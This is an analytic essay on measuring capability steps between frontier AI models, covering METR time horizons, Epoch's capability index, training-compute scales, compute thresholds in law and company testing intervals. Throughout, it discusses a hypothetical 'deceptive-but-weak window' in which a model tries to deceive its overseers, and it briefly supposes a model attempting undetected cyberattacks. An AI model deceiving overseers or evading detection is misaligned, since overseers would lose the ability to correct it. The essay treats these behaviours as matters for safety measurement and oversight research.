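METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, up from roughly 5 for Opus 4.5. But Lee (2026) observed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings.

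When few tasks lie near the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR demonstrated this by replacing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, which lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to fit those failures, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses at a shorter length.

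Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded its high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

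The human times are also unreliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. According to METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR warns that this number is too uncertain to rely on.

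METR also averages only the successful attempts, which creates a bias in the opposite direction, because a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. It also found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

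An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves every model's horizon by the same number of doublings, so the steps between models stay the same size. The models' levels do change, and a danger threshold stated in hours is compared with those levels, so an error of 2.3 times puts the threshold 1.2 doublings out of place relative to every model. If the error isn't uniform, the steps can be wrong too. For example, if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short compared with the rest, which could also make the doubling time wrong.

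As with the ECI, separate intervals for two models do not show how uncertain the step between them is. To get an interval for the step, METR would have to redraw the tasks repeatedly and compare the two models on the same set of tasks each time.

By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the model's result as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Because 16 hours is a lower limit, subtracting an earlier model's horizon from it gives only the smallest likely size of the step.

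### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR extended the range of task lengths in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on skills that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at programming.

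Two of the new tasks show how wide that difference can be. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Results like these are difficult to turn into a horizon. If a researcher needs two weeks to design a good test and no model produces a useful one, the result gives only an upper limit on the models' horizon for that kind of work. Adding the task to a pool of long programming problems would give a horizon somewhere between those for the two kinds of work, depending on how many tasks of each kind METR had included. The added length also comes from estimated human times, which were already the weakest part of TH1.1.

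### A 50% horizon and an 80% horizon

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and the two horizons can differ greatly. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was about ten, and the 80% horizon was little more than an hour.

The size of a step can depend on the success rate used. METR's original figures for o3 were 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, so the step from o3 to GPT-5 was 0.6 doublings at 50% and 0.3 at 80%. The sizes differ because METR gives each model's curve its own slope. If all models shared a slope, a given step would be the same number of doublings at every success rate. METR tried a shared slope and found that it predicted held-out results better than any of the alternatives, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats METR's usual method. Some of the apparent difference between the two step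 sizes is therefore probably noise in the estimated slopes.

A sudden jump that appears at only one success rate deserves some suspicion. For example, a reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was far above the existing trend, while its 80% horizon was on it. Fitting other reasonable curves brings the two horizons closer together, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raising their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

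A model's 50% horizon mostly describes what share of tasks of that length it can do, rather than its chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task might be among those the model always completes, and the average would not show this.

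The right success rate for a danger threshold depends on the consequences of failure for the model. A success rate well below 50% is enough if the model can try a cyberattack a hundred times without anyone noticing, but it needs to be much more reliable than 80% if one failed attempt would lead its developers to shut it down. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. The timed scale therefore has no direct measurement for plans that have to work the first time.

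### Other kinds of work

METR's headline figure pools software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so it does not measure hacking alone. METR's follow-up work on other fields found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so one model's horizons in two fields could differ much more than two models' horizons on the same tasks.

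Growth rates can differ too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems in the ECI. Developers can check answers automatically in programming and mathematics, so models are easier to train there by trial and error. Models take WeirdML without external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change.

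Companies have begun to publish comparable figures for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR had estimated for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. Even within OpenAI, success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

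In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons at 80% success. He calculated horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, a difference of more than five doublings. He got the longer figures by converting ECI scores into horizons, so the conversion may explain some of the gap.

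Part of the gap also comes from what "human time" means. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. A researcher who knows the code may finish the same job several times faster, so a job that METR would record as ten hours might count as one or two inside a company. A model's horizon is therefore shorter when measured in company hours, even if the model can do the same work. Naam mentions estimates of up to tenfold for this effect, which would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

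Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's figures are mixed. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. Unless the mix of tasks became easier, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam reports slower growth at an 80% success rate, which a developer who needs dependable help would notice more.

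### What human time leaves out

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small, unrepresentative group of people drawn largely from its own circles. The second objection mainly affects the level of the scale, because if METR's testers are uniformly faster than average, every horizon is too short by the same factor. The objection to the tasks is harder to answer. METR itself lists several ways they differ from ordinary work. A program scores all of them, none involves other agents who respond to what the model does, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes.

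These omissions matter a great deal for the deceptive-but-weak window, because a model that tries to deceive its overseers is dealing with people who may become suspicious, and one slip can expose it. It is also unclear what human time would mean for deception. A person can tell a convincing lie in a few seconds and keep it up for years, and neither duration measures how capable a model has to be to do the same. So the lower edge of the window has no obvious place on a scale of hours.

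The upper edge is somewhat easier to place, because some harmful projects consist largely of technical work whose length an expert could estimate. A project that would take a skilled person a working month, about 160 hours, is 3.3 doublings above a horizon of 16 hours. At the pace METR measured on TH1.1 for models since 2023, those doublings would take about 14 months. But TH1.1 has no task over 30 hours, so nobody has observed how success on it falls off at such lengths. A month of harmful work would also probably require the sort of judgment on which models did worst in November.

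## Scales based on training compute

Developers decide how much compute to use before a training run starts, whereas an ECI score or a time horizon can be measured only after the model has been trained and tested. Measuring compute requires no shared benchmarks or human completion times, and the scale has a true zero. Because compute is a single number, it is also easy to write into law. Lawmakers and companies were using it as a common unit by 2023, two years before METR and Epoch AI published their scales.

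There is reason to treat training compute as a rough measure of capability, because models improve fairly predictably when developers use more compute and keep their methods the same. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Why raw compute stopped tracking capability

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 13 index points.

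The main reason was post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's simplified example, a developer spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match a model that had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

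Better data and algorithms have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used the same training compute and does far better on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's outputs, makes it even harder to account for compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

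A finished model also has no fixed level of capability, because its performance depends partly on how much computation is used to run it. Toby Ord suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if its user ran it with 10,000 times as much computation. Such a model could cross a danger threshold months after its training ended.

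### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to adjust training compute for gains in efficiency. It is the compute that an earlier method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the old one achieved with 6 × 10²⁵, it is six times as efficient, and the run counts as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

Gains from better methods and bigger budgets multiply in effective compute. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute would grow thirtyfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative figure of about tenfold.

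The definition doesn't work for distilled models. As Epoch AI notes, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, but it doesn't let a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP exceed the capabilities that run achieved. Effective compute also can't be measured directly, because it depends on an estimate of the efficiency gain, usually made by comparing the capabilities of models whose training compute is known.

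### From compute to index units

Ho and colleagues make this comparison with the equation

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability on the scale, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in ln F, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Better algorithms or data raise b, so a model reaches the same C with less compute.

They first estimated k within three families of Meta's models. Compute has grown over the years as methods have improved, so fitting a line to all models would attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute. The four models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so b should be constant within a family and the slope of C against ln F gives k. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging about 0.17 (0.168 before rounding).

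With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for every model as C − k ln F. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The uncertainty in k matters a great deal. Multiplying compute by ten adds ln 10, or 2.303, to ln F, so it raises capability by 2.303k:

| | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
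|---|---|---|---|
| Units gained from ten times the compute | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| The same gain in ECI points | 6.6 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Compute multiple equivalent to 20 ECI points | about 1,100 | about 150 | about 67 |

Estimating the capability step from the compute step gives an error of less than a factor of two across this range. Estimating compute from capability puts k in the exponent, so the error can be much larger. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to either 67 or 1,100 times the compute, depending on which family's k is used.

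The yearly fall in compute is uncertain for the same reason. The estimate is 5 times with LLaMA's k, 4 times with LLaMA 2's and 20 times with LLaMA 3.1's, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. If k is low, extra compute accounts for little of the observed progress, so better methods must account for the rest. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. All three families came before reasoning models, so k is untested on the kind of model now closest to danger thresholds.

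They also fitted k to all models at once, despite the bias, which gave 0.22 and a yearly fall in required compute of about three times. Searching directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gave yearly falls of 2 to 400 times, with a median around ten. This second method can greatly overstate the yearly gain when two models are released close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

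If b₀ is the quality of the earlier method, the equation gives the logarithm of effective compute as (C − b₀)/k. This is the capability score in different units, with the uncertainty in k added, so effective compute derived this way can't serve as independent evidence of how large a step was.

### How fast methods improve

Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a 2024 analysis of 231 language models found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold, according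 to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author of the sixfold estimate, gave a best guess of tenfold after allowing for post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. This measures how little compute followers need to catch up, which is different from how fast the frontier moves. At k = 0.168, a sixtyfold gain from better methods would add about 16 index points a year with no extra compute, yet Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by only about 13 points a year from all causes. Even at k = 0.12, better methods would account for nearly all of that rise.

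*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this distinction. Over the period it covers, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and drove most of the progress. But the analysis excludes reasoning models, so it leaves out the change that let GPT-5 overtake GPT-4.5.

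It also found that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability. At the average k, a 61-fold difference corresponds to about 16 index points, so comparing the compute of two companies' models is a poor way to measure the step between them. Estimates that ignore these differences may also be biased. Ho concedes that one of his earlier papers treated all laboratories as equally efficient, and that correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

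### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that better methods raise b without changing k, so an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a large one. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, grew with compute. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP would give a factor of more than 20,000, but the largest experiment used only about 10¹⁸.

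If this holds at larger scales, no single efficiency multiplier is right for every model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stops rising if compute stays fixed. A developer that refined its methods on small runs and then scaled up sharply could get a larger step than the old k predicts, and this kind of step is the most likely to skip the deceptive-but-weak window.

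### Thresholds in law

Legal thresholds use raw compute, which is much easier to define than effective compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

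California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Several bills in Congress would add federal requirements, but none has become law.

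A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher capability each year. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP score about 7 index points higher each year from better methods alone. To keep the threshold at the same capability, lawmakers would have to cut it to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models must come down for this reason.

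The growing number of models covered is an argument for raising the EU threshold instead. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. This would keep the rules aimed at the largest models, but it would also exempt more models that are as capable as those the rules first covered. The Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them.

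Regulators also have no independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. None of the compute-threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model, so the model in Ord's example would stay below all their thresholds.

### Testing intervals in company policies

Early company policies used effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set it at a sixfold increase. Both also called for a test after every three months of fine-tuning.

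The equation converts these intervals into index points and, if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, into time:

| Increase in effective compute | ECI points at k = 0.168 | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 | 2.4 months |
| 4 times | 5.5 | 4.9 months |
| 6 times | 7.2 | 6.3 months |

At tenfold growth a year, the times would be about 50% longer. Rules of this kind limit the step between one tested model and the next. If k was right and the developer counted all its efficiency gains, a developer that tested at every doubling could skip a deceptive-but-weak window only if the window were narrower than about 3 index points. Counting all the gains is difficult when a small amount of reinforcement learning can replace most of the pre-training.

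Anthropic kept the factor of four when it revised its policy in 2024, but applied it to risk-relevant domains and added a trigger for six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI dropped its multiple in 2025. Its revised framework covers every new frontier model it plans to release, along with internal agents that substantially extend what its systems can do. This avoids the need to estimate effective compute but removes the numerical limit on the step between tests.

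### What a compute figure shows about a step

Compute is most useful for comparing models that share a training recipe, especially checkpoints from a single run. The developer knows the compute ratio between them exactly and can choose in advance how much compute to add before the next test. The recipe usually changes between generations, so the compute ratio leaves out the change in b, which may be the larger part of the step.

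Outsiders often don't know the compute ratio between two models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There are only informal estimates for Claude Mythos. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, estimates roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, based on assumptions about how many chips Anthropic used and for how long.

Some published training compute figures are inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 this way. When it tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The GPT-4.5 figure looks too low, because GPT-4.5 probably took more compute than GPT-5, and GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP if it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Using such figures to study how capability depends on compute would also be circular, because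 they are derived from benchmark scores.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare models by log-perplexity, which developers can also measure during training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Unlike raw compute, it reflects gains from more efficient pre-training. But it does not capture the effects of post-training, and scores are not directly comparable between companies that divide text into different units. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same log-perplexity, although even the earlier GPT-5 is about 25 index points above GPT-4.

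Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Compute has the same limitation, because a developer can choose the size of the next training run without knowing which dangerous capabilities the model will have by the end.

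## Measured sizes of steps between frontier models

The size of a step depends first on which two models count as successive. By OpenAI's version numbers, GPT-5 came one generation after GPT-4, and the step between them is about 24 ECI points. But in the 29 months between their releases, nine other models held the record for highest ECI. If each new record counts as a step, there were ten steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the largest was under 7 points.

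### Which models count as successive

The values that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 give very different answers under different definitions:

| Models treated as successive | Example | Size in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-numbered versions | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 18.6 |
| Record-holders | 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 to 6.6, median 2.0 |
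| One company's releases | Six steps from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 to 5.5 |
| | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark | 19.5 |
| Internal checkpoints | Not public | Unknown |

The right definition of a step depends on who needs the warning. If one company's misaligned model would alert every developer, the steps between record-holders matter most. But a tendency to deceive may depend on how a company trains its models. That company might then need one of its own models to fall in the range where models are deceptive but still weak, and its steps can be much larger than those between record-holders. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later, and Epoch AI's list has no Meta model between them. Muse Spark did not set a record, but for Meta it was a step almost as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

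Weaker models that arrive after a new record can fill the gap below it, but they come too late to serve as a warning because the stronger model already exists.

The definition matters much less for the overall pace of progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with four versions of its data: record-holders only, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily score that rises smoothly from one record to the next.

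### Why frequent releases make steps smaller

If capability rises steadily, the step between two releases is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between them. Epoch AI estimates that record-holding models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer releasing one model a year would take steps of 14 points and one releasing a model every month would take steps of about 1.2 points, though both would progress at the same rate.

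The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a thought experiment in which every other laboratory gives up and Anthropic has a far stronger model ready. Anthropic could release the model all at once on 1 January 2027, or release a hundred small upgrades leading up to it. A chart that counted new records would show one advance in the first case and a burst of a hundred in the second, though the final model would be the same.

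The release schedule can also distort the apparent speed of progress. If progress is a steady 14 points a year, the best public model is on average 7 points behind what developers could release when releases are yearly, and 0.6 points behind when they are monthly. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the public record by about 6 extra points even if research did not speed up. Epoch AI drew its smooth daily line between records to avoid this effect.

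### How long each leader lasted

Epoch AI has also dated each change of leader. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to 1.9 points, almost exactly the median step in the record.

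A long lead can end with a small step. GPT-4 came out about 3 points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to models of its era, and other developers needed nearly a year to match it. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that new leaders now arrive faster but bring smaller jumps than the first reasoning models did. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The September values show the same pattern, with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each raising the record by more than 6 points and no later model raising it by more than 3.2. Claude Fable 5.2 was an exception in November, when it raised the record by 5 points.

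Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. When it published the record of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5. By September, new data had put Claude Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points, adding a change of leader after the fact. A stricter rule would make several leads moderately longer.

The Bayesian version of the index gives the probability that one model is better than another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. They also report that switching to this version moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That is small compared with the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but half the median step between record-holders.

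### The same steps in different units

The table below gives the sizes of six steps between models, in each unit for which both models have figures. The ECI values date from September 2026, except in the last row, which uses the Bayesian version. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Step | ECI points | Ho and colleagues' units | Doublings of 50% time horizon | Training compute | Time between releases |
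|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 23.8 (19.9 to 29.2) | 1.05 | 5.9 | about 3 times | 29 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to GPT-5 | 20, by definition | 0.84 | — | — | 14 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.7) | 0.14 | 0.8 | — | 4 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 (−2.0 to 2.7) | — | 0.6 | — | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 5.0 | — | 1.3 | — | 2 months |
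| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | — | — | — | — |

Four of these steps start or end at GPT-5, whose score Epoch AI fixes at exactly 150, so the uncertainty in each step comes only from the other model's score. In the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, both scores are uncertain, but their intervals (148.0 to 152.7 and 153.3 to 156.6) do not overlap, so the step is very probably real.

The horizons are less certain. In the January 2026 estimates from METR (2026), GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9, and GPT-5's was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. Pairing opposite ends of the two intervals gives a step of between 4.1 and 8.2 doublings. That range overstates the uncertainty in the step, but METR has not published an interval for it.

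Training compute gives by far the smallest estimate of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, and labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At the average rate Ho and colleagues found within Meta's model families, tripling the compute adds less than 5 index points. If the figures are right, better methods and data account for the other 19 points of the step.

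GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have level ECI scores, but METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 50% longer, so only METR's scale shows a step between them. This may be because most of METR's tasks involve programming, and Claude models tend to be better at programming than their general scores indicate. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two horizons' intervals overlap a great deal.

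Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out only ten weeks apart, and the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If minutes measure capability, then, as the essay on measuring AI points out, this one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Counting doublings avoids this absurd result, because the update was 1.3 doublings, less than a quarter of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

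Even the 1.3 doublings depend on a handful of tasks. Without the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 431 minutes, whereas METR (2026) found that most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon also changed that little, the step between the two models shrinks to about half a doubling.

Three of the steps in the table come to roughly 4 index points per doubling, a little below the rule of thumb of 5. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit any such rule.

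Ho and colleagues suggest using the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, because many researchers have used both models and know roughly how they differ. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is one unit above GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, and the step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 took 15. Ho and colleagues warn that people's impressions of models are vague, and that it's hard to say what a system two units ahead could do.

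The table omits the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 because the public index leaves out models from before 2023. To compare that jump with the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Epoch AI had to use the benchmarks that were prominent in each period. It found dramatic gains in both cases, but this doesn't show which jump was larger.

### Months of progress as a unit

People often express a gap between models as time, for instance by saying that one company is six months behind another. The conversion divides the gap by the rate of progress. At 14 points a year, the 5-point gap from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 equals about four months. At 6 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning, it equals about ten. Because a month of progress represents more capability when the rate is higher, anyone who uses the unit has to state the period over which the rate was measured.

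The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the method. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model 8 index points behind the frontier on average, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. It estimated the delay at four months.

To get the four months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and looked back for the most recent time when the record-holder was not significantly better. It used a generous test, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of refits to resampled data. Requiring the open model's estimated score to exceed the old record lengthens the delay to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the yearly trend gives about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and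 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The same 8 points can therefore correspond to between four months and more than eight. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

Time is a more natural unit for a model's departure from the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended to 9 November 2026, gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-holder. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the top of that range and 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI fitted the line under the older version of the index, so a small part of the difference may come from the change of method.

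### The change of pace in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record and used a computer to find where the first should give way to the second. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before the break, in April 2024, and by 0.689 units a year (about 16 points) after it. A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from December 2021 onward, found a similar change, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

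April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the change. The early date may be a result of the method used to find it. When Epoch AI compared eight possible curves, the one that fit the data best had separate lines for older models and reasoning models, with a sudden rise between them and a steeper slope for the reasoning models. Epoch AI's current lines are nearly 5 points apart in September 2024. A method that has to join its two lines end to end can only account for a sudden rise by starting the steeper line early.

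Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration from October, while Ho and colleagues cite a possible drop in doubling time from seven months to four, which would be a 75% acceleration.

The break may be a false alarm. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method quickly detected a doubling of pace but raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs with no change. If one in five of the periods checked contained a real doubling, only about 40% of the method's alarms would be real, even if it detected every doubling.

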